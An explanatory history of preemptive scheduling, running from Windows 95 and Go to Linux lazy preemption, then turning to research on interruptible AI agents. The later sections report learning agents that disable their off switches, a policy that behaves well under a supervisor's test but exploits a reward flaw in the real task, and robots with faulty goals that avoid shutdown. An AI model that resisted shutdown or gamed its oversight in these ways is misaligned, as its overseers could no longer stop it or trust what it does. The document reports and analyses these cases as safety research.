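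According to Microsoft, Windows NT raised the priority of ready threads at random, so the one holding the lock would eventually run, while Windows 95 identified the thread holding the lock and raised it to the priority of the waiting thread. The second method is more direct, but neither can help if the thread with the lock is stuck in a loop.

An interrupt can also stop a program that holds one lock and still needs another. Microsoft's *A Level 3 Volume Lock Might Deadlock on Windows 95* describes a 32-bit program that has locked a disk and is about to request a stronger lock on it. The timer interrupts it, and a 16-bit program tries to write to the same disk. The 16-bit program takes a lock belonging to the Windows kernel and then has to wait for the disk. When the 32-bit program resumes, it needs the kernel lock to get the stronger disk lock, so the two programs wait for each other forever.

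Microsoft's own disk utilities avoided this deadlock by taking both disk locks during a single call to 16-bit code. They held the Win16Mutex throughout the call, so no 16-bit program could run between taking the first lock and the second. In effect, they went back to cooperative scheduling while an interruption could cause a deadlock. Microsoft found no workable alternative in purely 32-bit code and fixed the fault in a later release of Windows 95.

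If a thread never releases its lock, the remaining option is to end the thread, but that may not release the lock either. Microsoft's *Interrupting Threads in Critical Sections* warned programmers on Windows NT and Windows 95 about ending a thread while it was inside `printf`, a common function that prints text. The function's lock would stay locked, and every other thread in the program that tried to print would wait forever. The same can happen with the lock on a program's memory. Microsoft's current documentation, *TerminateThread function (processthreadsapi.h)*, still advises programmers to end a thread this way only if they know exactly what it is doing at that moment.

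## 2013 to 2026: Go and Linux stop relying on voluntary yielding

Desktop and server systems now schedule ordinary programs preemptively, but voluntary yielding survived inside programs that divide their own work into tasks and inside operating systems. The programming language Go relied on it until 2020, and Linux offered it for the system's own code until 2026. In both projects, developers first added more places where code would yield, then turned to interruption when that proved too slow or unreliable.

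### Why programs schedule their own tasks

A Go program can contain thousands of small tasks called *goroutines*. The operating system schedules only the threads they run on. The Go *runtime*, support code built into every Go program, assigns goroutines to those threads. So a goroutine that never yields can freeze its own program but not other programs, just as a stuck 16-bit program on Windows NT could freeze only the 16-bit group.

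A voluntary switch takes less work than a switch after a timer interrupt, which has to save all the processor's registers. Up to version 1.10, Go switched goroutines only at function calls. Clements (2019) explains in *Proposal: Non-cooperative goroutine preemption* that the compiler can ensure no register holds anything important at those points, so the runtime has little to save.

Tasks that yield voluntarily may also need fewer locks, as Windows 3.1 programs did. Go programmers benefit less from this, since goroutines can run on several processors at once and need locks for shared data anyway. But voluntary yielding also helped Go's *garbage collector*, which frees memory the program no longer uses. The collector has to find every pointer (a stored memory address) that a goroutine holds, and the compiler recorded the pointers' locations only for certain safe points in the code. As long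 as goroutines stopped only at those points, the collector could find every pointer.

### A check at the start of each function

In the earliest versions of Go, a goroutine ran until it yielded explicitly or had to wait for something, such as a network message. Go 1.2, released in 2013, could make a goroutine yield at its next function call. *Cooperation and Preemption*, a chapter of the online book *Go: Under the Hood*, explains how this worked without slowing programs down.

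Most Go functions already began by checking whether the goroutine was about to run out of stack, the memory that holds its function calls. To interrupt a goroutine, the runtime replaced the limit in this check with a value that no real stack could satisfy. The next check failed, and the code that normally enlarges the stack detected the request and yielded. If the thread held one of the runtime's own locks or was allocating memory, the runtime cancelled the request and let the goroutine continue.

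This did nothing about a loop that calls no functions. The book gives an example:

```
func main() {
    runtime.GOMAXPROCS(1)
    go func() {
        for {
        }
    }()
    time.Sleep(time.Millisecond)
    println("OK")
}
```

The first line of `main` limits the program to running one goroutine at a time. The program then starts a second goroutine, which loops forever. The main goroutine sleeps for a millisecond and should then print "OK". Before Go 1.14, the program never printed "OK" because the loop never reached a check that would let the main goroutine run again.

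According to Clements, complete freezes like this were extreme cases and often pointed to faulty code. The most common problem in real use was garbage collection, because the collector sometimes has to stop all goroutines and must wait for the slowest. If a program runs on 64 processors and one goroutine spends 50 milliseconds in a loop without function calls, the other 63 goroutines stop almost immediately and their processors are idle until the loop ends, which wastes more than 3 seconds of processor time in total.

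### Go's developers reject checks inside loops

The obvious remedy was to have the compiler put a check in every loop as well. David Chase, a Go developer, got the check down to a single instruction, but it still slowed a large set of benchmarks by 7.8% on average, and a handful by much more. An extra instruction makes the most difference in short loops, which are also where speed matters most. Other improvements since Go 1.9 had made up for most of the slowdown, leaving programs only 1% slower on average than under that version, but Clements still considered the slowdown from the checks unacceptable.

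The runtime also couldn't use the check to stop one particular goroutine, and stopped loops all had to resume together. The check worked by deliberately causing a memory error, which confused debuggers.

Java had a similar problem, and its developers found a compromise with less overhead. Its compiler used to leave checks out of some counted loops to make them faster, so a long loop could delay everything else. Since JDK 10, according to *Go: Under the Hood*, the compiler has split such a loop into an inner loop without checks and an outer loop with them. It now automatically does what Windows programmers were once advised to do themselves, which is to divide long jobs into pieces.

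### Go 1.14 interrupts loops with a signal

Go 1.14, released in 2020, no longer needs the goroutine to reach a check. On Unix-like systems it uses a *signal*, a notification from the operating system that interrupts a thread and runs a preset function in it. The sequence is roughly this:

1. A monitoring thread finds that a goroutine has been running for more than 10 milliseconds.
2. It sets the false stack limit, as before, and also sends a signal to the goroutine's thread.
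3. If the goroutine calls a function first, it yields there in the usual way.
4. Otherwise the signal interrupts it, and the runtime looks at the exact instruction it had reached.
5. If that instruction is not a safe point, the runtime lets the goroutine continue and tries again later.
6. If it is, the runtime changes the address at which the goroutine will resume, so that it appears to have called a function that saves all the registers and yields.

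The runtime later restores the goroutine's registers, and the goroutine continues where it stopped. Code with many function calls usually yields at step 3, which has less overhead, and the signal interrupts loops that would never reach that step.

Step 5 is necessary mainly because of the garbage collector. Go code can briefly convert a pointer into an ordinary number. If the goroutine stopped at that moment and the number was the only record of some data's location, the collector could free the data while the program still needed it. A similar danger exists while a goroutine is storing a pointer during a collection.

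The developers considered having the compiler record the location of every pointer at nearly every instruction, but the records would have been too large. Instead, when the collector examines an interrupted goroutine, it treats anything in the innermost part of the stack that looks like a pointer as one. The collector may therefore keep some unused memory longer, but it doesn't free memory still in use.

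The book describes 10 milliseconds as the upper limit on how long a loop can delay the rest of the program. That claim is slightly too strong, since the runtime may have to try several times, and Clements warned that safe points could be rare in some tight loops. But the example program above now prints "OK". It hangs again if the user turns off the signals, which Go still allows for debugging.

### Yield calls in the Linux kernel

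Linux can take the processor from any ordinary program. "Userspace is always preemptible", as Arora (2023) notes in *Make the kernel preemptible*. The dispute was about the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. When a program asks to read a file or needs more memory, kernel code does the work on its behalf, and this can take a long time. Traditional Unix kernels kept the processor until they had finished or gave it up voluntarily, and Linux began the same way. It later offered four modes, which Corbet (2023) describes in *Revisiting the kernel's preemption models (part 1)*:

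- **None:** Kernel code gives up the processor only when it finishes, has to wait, or reaches an explicit yield call.
- **Voluntary:** The same, with many more places where it can yield.
- **Full:** Linux can interrupt kernel code almost anywhere, except where something forbids it. The usual reason is that the code holds a *spinlock*, a lock whose waiters keep checking it in a loop instead of going to sleep.
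- **Real-time:** Linux can interrupt even most code that holds a spinlock.

Interrupting tasks more often, like shortening time slices, speeds up responses but often reduces the total work done. It also makes tasks more likely to lose the processor while they hold a lock. Companies running large servers often preferred the first two modes for these reasons.

Those modes depended on `cond_resched()`, which checks whether another task should run and, if so, yields. Programmers had placed hundreds of these calls in long-running parts of the kernel. *The long road to lazy preemption* (Corbet, 2024) objects that the kernel yields this way only where a developer thought to add a call. Some calls are surely unnecessary, and some places that need one don't have it.

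Linus Torvalds called the calls "annoying and random". In a patch that Schneider (2026) reviewed, Peter Zijlstra, who maintains the kernel's scheduler, described their placement as "mostly cargo cult", meaning that programmers copied them without good reason. He said other calls were responses to workloads that were hard to reproduce.

Some evidence supports this view. In July 2026, Heiko Carstens pointed out that comments in encryption code for IBM mainframes described an effect that `cond_resched()` had never had. His patches, *s390: Remove or replace cond_resched() calls* (Carstens, 2026), replaced those calls with a short sleep. Missing calls may do more damage. After production machines locked up in the "none" mode, Heo (2026) suspected that frequent hardware interrupts had kept the kernel's file compression code from reaching its next yield point.

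In 2023, Ankur Arora proposed that Linux clear large blocks of memory with a single processor instruction. This was faster, but the instruction could run long enough to delay other tasks, and a programmer can't put a yield call in the middle of an instruction. A hardware interrupt can still arrive while it runs, so a kernel that allows preemption there can switch to another task. The debate over Arora's patch led to lazy preemption.

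Not everyone thought the older modes had to be removed. In an exchange quoted in a 2023 message from Thomas Gleixner, Steven Rostedt compared placing yield calls to a game of whack-a-mole. Paul McKenney agreed but said developers could solve that problem and still let users choose a mode when they built the kernel.

### Lazy preemption: a request, then a deadline

Lazy preemption gives a task some time to reach a convenient stopping point and interrupts it if it doesn't. It uses two flags, one for a switch that can wait and one for a switch that can't:

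1. When another ordinary task should run, Linux sets the lazy flag on the current one.
2. If the current task finishes its work in the kernel or has to wait for something, Linux switches at that point.
3. If the lazy flag is still set at the next clock tick, Linux sets the urgent flag too.
4. Linux then interrupts the task as soon as it is safe to do so, for instance once the task has released any kernel spinlock.

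If the waiting task is a real-time one, Linux sets the urgent flag immediately.

Suppose the clock ticks every 4 milliseconds and the kernel spends 100 milliseconds clearing memory for one program. In "none" mode, another task might wait the full 100 milliseconds if the code contains no yield call. With lazy preemption, it waits at most about 4 milliseconds. A kernel job that takes 1 millisecond and starts just after a tick still runs without interruption, as it would in "none" mode.

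In general, if the deadline is *D* and the longest stretch in which the system can't safely interrupt a task is *U*, another task waits at most about

*D* + *U*

for the processor, assuming it is next in line. Under cooperative scheduling, the wait depended on the longest run of any program. Here a programmer who forgets to yield costs the others no more than the deadline, and tasks that yield in time are never interrupted by force. But *U* still depends on how the code is written. A kernel function that holds a spinlock for 50 milliseconds delays the switch by 50 milliseconds however short the deadline is.

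Go follows much the same pattern, although it makes its request and sends the signal together, after 10 milliseconds have already passed.

Linux 6.13 added lazy preemption, which Molnar (2024) submitted in *Scheduler changes for v6.13*. In an early test by Mike Galbraith, it got slightly less work done than the voluntary mode. In 2026, Linux 7.0 removed the "none" and "voluntary" modes on the main processor families, including x86 and 64-bit ARM. The eventual goal, according to Molnar's summary of that version's scheduler changes (2026), is to remove `cond_resched()` altogether. The function already does nothing on those processor families, and Chinner (2026) urged developers to start removing the calls instead of adding more.

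Shrikanth Hegde, another kernel developer, suggested keeping the older modes and letting users switch to them on a running machine. If a program slowed down after an upgrade, they could switch back and see whether preemption was the cause. Zijlstra (2026) worried that people would switch back every time the machine started and never investigate. He replied that anyone who knew enough to be useful could change the line and rebuild the kernel.

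### A database at half speed

A slowdown of this kind appeared within weeks. Dipietro's *Restore PREEMPT_NONE as default* (April 2026) reported that the PostgreSQL database handled about half as many transactions on a test version of Linux 7.0 as on the same version with the old mode restored. The test was run at Amazon on a machine with 96 virtual processors, using 1,024 simultaneous clients. With lazy preemption, the processors spent 55% of their time waiting for a single spinlock in PostgreSQL.

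Normally a process holds this lock for only a few instructions. Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer, found that the test ran with *huge pages* turned off. This setting makes Linux manage memory in large blocks instead of 4-kilobyte ones. With small blocks, processes kept accessing memory that the kernel had not yet set up for them. Each time, the kernel took some microseconds to set it up, often while the process held the lock.

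Freund guessed that lazy preemption made this worse by switching away from the process holding the lock more often. Like the Win16Mutex, the lock stays locked when its holder loses the processor. At one point in the slow runs, 838 connections were waiting for a spinlock. With the old mode restored, most connections were waiting for data to reach the disk, which is normal for this kind of work.

Dipietro repeated the test with huge pages on, and also with them off on other machines. These are some of the results, in transactions per second:

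| Amazon machine | Huge pages | Lazy preemption | Old mode restored | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m8g.24xlarge (ARM) | off | 50,752 | 98,566 | +94% |
| m8g.24xlarge (ARM) | on | 186,665 | 189,934 | +2% |
| m8g.8xlarge (ARM) | off | 49,097 | 85,797 | +75% |
| m8g.2xlarge (ARM) | off | 23,439 | 21,379 | −9% |
| m7i.24xlarge (x86) | off | 63,490 | 67,314 | +6% |
| m7i.2xlarge (x86) | off | 16,616 | 23,381 | +41% |

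On the original machine, turning on huge pages made the database more than three and a half times as fast, a far larger gain than restoring the old mode gave. With huge pages on, the choice of mode hardly mattered. Freund concluded that nobody should run a database this large without them, and saw little reason to worry if running without them was the only way to trigger the problem.

The blog post *PREEMPT_NONE is dead, your Postgres probably doesn't care* gives the same advice, but overstates the case. It argues that the slowdown disappears if any one condition of the test changes, including the number of processors, but Dipietro's figures show the slowdown on several smaller machines. It also says that the "none" mode would never have interrupted a process holding the lock, but Zijlstra pointed out in the discussion of Dipietro's report that every mode, including "none", can switch tasks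 when the kernel returns to a program's own code, whether or not the program holds a lock. The modes differ only in what happens while kernel code is running.

Zijlstra also said he wasn't sure he could explain the result. Freund was baffled that the effect grew on larger ARM machines but seemed to shrink on larger x86 ones. The measurements show that an interruption at a bad moment can greatly reduce performance, but the exact cause remained unsettled.

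### Asking for a few more microseconds

Zijlstra's proposed remedy was a feature that also arrived in Linux 7.0, the *time slice extension*. A program can now tell the kernel that it is in the middle of something short and would like to finish. *Restartable Sequences*, part of the kernel's documentation, gives the code, which in simplified form is:

```
request = 1;
update_shared_data();
request = 0;
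if (granted)
    rseq_slice_yield();
```

The program sets `request` before it starts the delicate work. If nothing interrupts it, it clears `request` and carries on, with almost no overhead. If an interrupt arrives and the Linux kernel would otherwise switch to another task, it can set `granted` and let the program continue for a moment. The program is then supposed to yield as soon as it finishes the delicate work.

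When Linux grants an extension, it starts a timer, and takes the processor back if the program is still running when the timer goes off. A program also loses the extension if it makes any request to the kernel other than to yield, since that could take much longer. Without these limits, a program could set `request`, never clear it and keep the processor forever, as it could on Windows 3.1.

The extension is 5 microseconds by default, and an administrator can raise it to 50. If a normal time slice is 4 milliseconds, the default extension lengthens it by about an eighth of a percent. Five microseconds is long enough to update a few fields in memory and release a lock, but far too short for a program that reads a file while holding one.

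Freund objected to this as a fix for PostgreSQL because users would need a new feature of Linux 7.0 to avoid a slowdown that exists only in Linux 7.0, and the feature is off unless it is enabled when the kernel is built. PostgreSQL would need changes too, and he doubted its developers should add them to versions already in use. Zijlstra answered that people who install the newest kernel can be expected to install the newest PostgreSQL. The next version of PostgreSQL no longer has this spinlock, though Freund named at least one other that many processes often compete for.

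The extension may also be a poor match for this slowdown. Linux grants it when an interrupt is about to return to the program's own code. If Freund's guess is right, many of the harmful switches happened earlier, while the kernel was still setting up memory for the process that held the lock. Freund still planned to try the extension because he expected it to help performance in other situations, and Zijlstra reported that it was working well for Oracle. Linux did not bring back the old mode, and in July 2026 developers were removing its remaining code. Durlu (2026) tested the patches on IBM mainframes and found no change in behaviour.

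## 2016 to 2025: Learning agents that change their behaviour when interrupted

Timer interrupts did not change a Windows program's code, but interruptions may change how an agent behaves if it is still learning. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more. If interruptions reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid them, and if they increase its reward, it may learn to seek them. Researchers have tried to prevent this with learning rules that ignore interruptions, and with goals that give an agent a reason to let a person stop it.

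### How interruptions change the task

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and an operator then has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, outdoor work earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although the operator only meant to get it out of the rain.

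A learner may also disable the button that stops it. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simulated agent on a grid that learned by trial and error to take a detour, disable the button and return to collecting reward. Its total reward was 9,945, slightly less than the maximum. The opposite problem is that a learner may come to rely on interruptions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives the example of a supervisor who keeps a car from driving off the road during training but won't be there afterwards.

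When an operator interrupts an agent, in effect preempting it, Orseau and Armstrong treat the interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. An interruption has three parts: a rule for when to interrupt, a substitute *policy* (a way of choosing actions, such as always standing still), and a probability *θ* that the interruption takes effect when the rule is met.

An agent is *safely interruptible* if, for any such rule and any substitute policy, *θ* can rise to 1 over time while the agent's own policy still becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task, so that it ends up acting as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

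*θ* has to start below 1 because an agent that operators always stop at the same place can't learn what lies beyond it. The paper gives one schedule as *θ* = 1 − *c*/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far and *c* is a constant of at most 1. If *c* is 1 and the operator holds the button down, the agent still follows its own policy about 7% of the time after a million steps, which would be too often for an emergency stop. A smaller *c* lowers this figure but gives the agent fewer chances to explore. The proof allows for an operator who presses the button constantly, so a real system could probably raise *θ* faster.

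### Q-learning ignores interruptions and Sarsa doesn't

Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning methods, both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each action, the agent receives a reward *r*, reaches a new state *s′* and adjusts the estimate.

Q-learning:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

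Sarsa:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − *α*) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*r* + *γ* *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)]

The learning rate *α* sets how far one update moves the estimate, and the discount *γ* sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. In Q-learning, the maximum is over all actions *a′* in the new state, so the update is calculated as if the agent will choose the best one. In Sarsa, *a′* is the action that actually comes next, even if an operator forced it.

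An example adapted from Orseau and Armstrong's proof shows the effect. Indoors, a robot can sort boxes for a reward of 0.9 and stay there, or carry a box out for 1. Outdoors, it can carry another box in for 1 or come in empty-handed for 0. The discount factor is 0.5. Without interruptions, always carrying is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Sorting once and then carrying is worth 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9, so the robot should carry.

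Now an operator sometimes interrupts the robot outdoors and makes it come in empty-handed, which is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. When this happens, the two rules use different values to update the estimate for carrying a box out:

- Q-learning uses the best outdoor action, worth 2, and gets 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The estimate doesn't change.
- Sarsa uses the forced action, worth 1, and gets 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate falls from 2 to 1.95.

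After two more interruptions in a row, Sarsa's estimate is about 1.86, below the 1.9 for sorting, and the robot starts to prefer staying indoors. If the operator interrupts half of its visits outdoors, the estimates settle at these values:

| Learning rule | Carry a box out | Sort boxes | Robot prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2.0 | 1.9 | carrying |
| Sarsa | 1.7 | 1.8 | sorting |

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. There must be finitely many states, each reachable from every other, rewards must be bounded, and the learning rate must shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state despite the interruptions, while choosing the action that looks best more and more often. Sarsa meets the same standard if *a′*, the next action used in its update, is drawn from the agent's own policy, regardless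 of what the operator made the agent do.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves a weaker result for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No one could build such an agent, but the result shows that even a very capable learner need not learn to resist interruption.

An agent that ignores interruptions can lose reward. In the example, the Q-learning robot keeps going outdoors and earns a discounted total of about 1.67, although it could earn 1.8 by sorting. Orseau and Armstrong also point out that an agent with an interruption scheduled for 2 a.m. every night should arrange its work so that the stop does little harm. In operating-system terms, it should reach a safe point first, but an agent that acts as if the interruption will never come has no reason to prepare. They leave this problem open and suggest it may need a completely different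 solution.

### The same rule makes agents ignore damage

Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether all learning methods could be made safe, including *policy search*, which adjusts the policy directly. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy that earns the most reward overall. In a simulation with an off switch, the evolution strategy and ordinary Sarsa learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and the modified Sarsa left it alone.

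In a second simulation, the agent passed a bottle of whisky. Drinking it earned a small reward but made many later moves random. Here Q-learning and the modified Sarsa drank the whisky and did worse than the other two algorithms, which didn't drink it. A rule that ignores the difference between the action an agent chooses and the one it carries out also ignores damage to the agent itself. Langlois and Everitt note that designers can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing which changes the learner treats as part of its environment.

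In their third simulation, a supervisor tested each policy in a simulated task before allowing it to do the real one. The reward contained a flaw that an agent could exploit in both tasks. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the test and exploit the flaw in the real task. Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw in both, so the supervisor kept stopping it. Q-learning earned far less than the evolution strategy as a result, but its attempts made the flaw obvious.

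### One agent learns from another's interruptions

When several agents learn together, it isn't enough for each to ignore its own interruptions, because it can also learn from the others'. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, which slows both cars. He doesn't brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car, which is never interrupted, loses a little reward for driving too close but gains more from the higher speed, so it learns to tailgate. When snow falls and Adam needs to brake, he can't do so safely.

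Similarly, if one learning agent on a shared machine gets the processor whenever the system interrupts another, it may learn to provoke those interruptions.

The original definition doesn't extend well to groups, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, which changes as they learn. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define *dynamic safe interruptibility* by how the agents learn at each step. The agents must keep exploring every state and action as *θ* rises to 1. The probability of any particular update, given the current estimates, the state and the action, must not depend on *θ*.

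"Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" (2017) proves that *joint action learners* can meet its definition of safe interruptibility, which requires that interruptions neither prevent agents from exploring nor affect what they learn from each action. These agents observe what every agent did and estimate a value for each combination of actions. An interruption changes how often a combination occurs but not the reward it earns, so Q-learning meets the definition if the agents explore enough.

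The same rule fails for *independent learners*, which see only their own actions. The proof uses two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and earn a reward of 1 if they match. Suppose the second agent has learned to choose 0 but picks at random 20% of the time, so it chooses 0 in 90% of rounds. The first agent then earns 0.9 on average by choosing 0. If interruptions force the second agent to choose 1 in nine rounds out of ten, choosing 0 earns the first agent only 0.09 on average. The first agent can't tell that its partner was forced, so it learns that 0 is a bad choice.

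The remedy is to tell every agent after each step whether any agent was interrupted and, if so, have them all discard that step. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that this works in their model, where the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on the outcome of the action. If it did, discarding steps could mislead the agents. For example, if an operator interrupted a car only when it had skidded, the remaining data would contain no skids.

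### The off-switch game

An agent that plans ahead may avoid a shutdown it has never experienced. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Under certain conditions, an agent reliably prevents its own shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen without it, and causes the shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen with it. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues look for a goal that would make such an agent let a human decide whether to shut it down.

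In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human. The human knows *U*. The robot doesn't, but its goal is to get the human as much value as possible. It has three options:

- Act without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch. On average this is worth E[*U*], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Wait. A rational human allows the action if *U* is positive and otherwise switches the robot off, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)].

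The value of deferring to the human is therefore

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

The robot's gain from waiting for the human is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action's value, *U*, being positive and some to it being negative. Suppose *U* is +2 or −1 with equal probability. Acting is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the robot waits, the human prevents the loss, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, a gain of 0.5.

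The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it also depends on the human's judgement. The last column of this table shows how often the human can make the wrong choice before acting alone becomes better, assuming mistakes are equally likely in both cases:

| Robot's probability that *U* is +2 | Act | Wait | Gain from waiting | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 33% |
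| 90% | 1.70 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 5% |
| 99% | 1.97 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 0.5% |

A robot that is 99% sure its action is right would stop deferring to a human who is wrong once in a hundred times. The game includes no penalty for asking, but the robot would also stop deferring if asking reduced its payoff by more than 0.01. Sometimes a robot should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

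Designers could make the robot less certain than the evidence warrants so that it defers more often, but this also makes it less useful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a robot that is too uncertain asks so often that it is inefficient. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises the more basic doubts that an AI agent might not value learning and, even if it does, might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot has other ways to find out *U*, it may do better to disable the switch, investigate and then decide for itself.

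The argument also depends on why the human presses the switch. If shutdowns are random, waiting never beats the better of the other two options. A timer interrupt on a shared machine is much like a random shutdown, because it carries no information about whether the agent's next action is a good one. The off-switch game therefore gives the agent no reason to yield to a scheduler, unless its goal also includes the work of the waiting tasks.

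### A robot with the wrong goal

The robot in the game is uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers what happens if a programmer has made a mistake. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In 10% of robots, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. A faulty robot therefore values the risky action at 2 or 54, both better than the safe action, so nothing the human says can change its choice. The loss of 50 occurs in 5% of cases and lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% earn at most 2 each, which adds at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

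Adding an off switch that the robot can choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects to do better by continuing. If the robot has to obey, the human can ask for the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else, which makes the average 0.9.

Even this fails if a faulty robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works. Carey considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes faulty robots shut down, but it also makes working robots shut down needlessly. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit.

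Carey therefore recommends a small, verified shutdown module that works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong, and that the robot has no incentive to remove. The first requirement resembles the timer interrupt, which works no matter how badly a program is written. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly advises developers to put stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop.

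### When the human and the AI know different things

The off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code that should delete files on a user's computer. Only the user knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

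| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth an average of −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth an average of 2. The average over all four cases is then 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks first only when the code is modern. The user can then infer that any code the assistant asks about is modern, and again refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So under the best policy, the assistant sometimes bypasses a perfectly rational human, even though they have the same goal.

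Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If the user can see the whole number, the best policy waits for only one of the two types of code. Letting the assistant send short messages can also reduce waiting. But if the assistant can report everything it has observed, always waiting is again among the best policies. This is a reason for AI agents to give complete reports to whoever can stop them, although a person may not have time to read them.

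### Agents that learn in use and models whose training is over

The results on Q-learning, Sarsa and groups of learners concern agents that learn while someone interrupts them. A language model whose training is over doesn't update its *weights*, the numbers set by training, when a harness pauses it, so it can't gradually learn to avoid pauses the way the warehouse robot does. It can still react to an interruption recorded in its prompt, and developers may later train a new version on records of interrupted runs.

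The results matter more for training, if the harness interrupts the model while it earns rewards. But the proofs for Q-learning assume a finite table, and developers usually train language models with forms of policy search, which Orseau and Armstrong's proofs don't cover.

The off-switch game doesn't require learning from past interruptions, so it could apply to a model that has finished training and plans towards a goal. It shows what an ideal agent with particular beliefs and goals would do. A language model may not calculate the value of waiting, so developers have to test whether it accepts being stopped. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the game to many steps and replaces the built-in uncertainty with a learned reward for choosing well between acting and asking, which is closer to something developers could train.

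A trained model can also accept an interruption and then resume badly. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated drones. Another controller sometimes took over to avoid a hazard, and the drone was more likely to collide after it regained control. The drone's memory had kept changing during the takeover in response to manoeuvres it hadn't chosen, whereas a paused program's saved registers stay the same. The most successful of three new designs, in which the drone received a signal when another controller had replaced its action, had 74% fewer collisions after interruptions than a standard design also trained with interruptions.

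Language models have similar difficulties. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) reports that models that do well on undisturbed problems can do worse when someone cuts their reasoning short or changes the task partway through. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models as web agents and found that even capable ones often kept relying on outdated assumptions after the user changed the request. An interrupted agent may also have delegated work to other agents that are still running. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore calls for systems that track delegated work, so that overseers can stop it too, and for procedures to resume safely if the interruption was unnecessary.

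## 2024 to 2026: Schedulers for AI agents that share models and machines

Software that runs several AI agents often has a fixed number of slots, and an agent keeps its slot until it finishes. This is cooperative scheduling, and it has led to failures much like those of early Windows. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) draws examples from more than 40,000 problem reports about six agent systems, including OpenClaw, Codex and Claude Code. In one report, background tasks took every slot in OpenClaw and blocked a user's message for more than six hours. In another, sub-agents that had finished their work kept their slots for over 11 minutes, so new requests queued until someone stepped in. In a third, a faulty loop sent so many requests to the model's provider that it used up the rate limit for all the agents in the system. The paper describes individual cases and doesn't report how common each kind of failure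 is.

From 2024, researchers and companies designed schedulers to prevent such failures. They borrowed queues, time slices and limits from operating systems, but agents often take longer to interrupt than ordinary programs, and switching between them adds far more overhead.

### Where a scheduler can pause an agent

An agent works in *turns*. A turn starts with a message to the agent and ends with its reply. In between, the harness may call the model and run tools many times. In each call, the model reads the prompt and then writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires a long series of computations on a chip. A scheduler can pause the agent at any of these levels.

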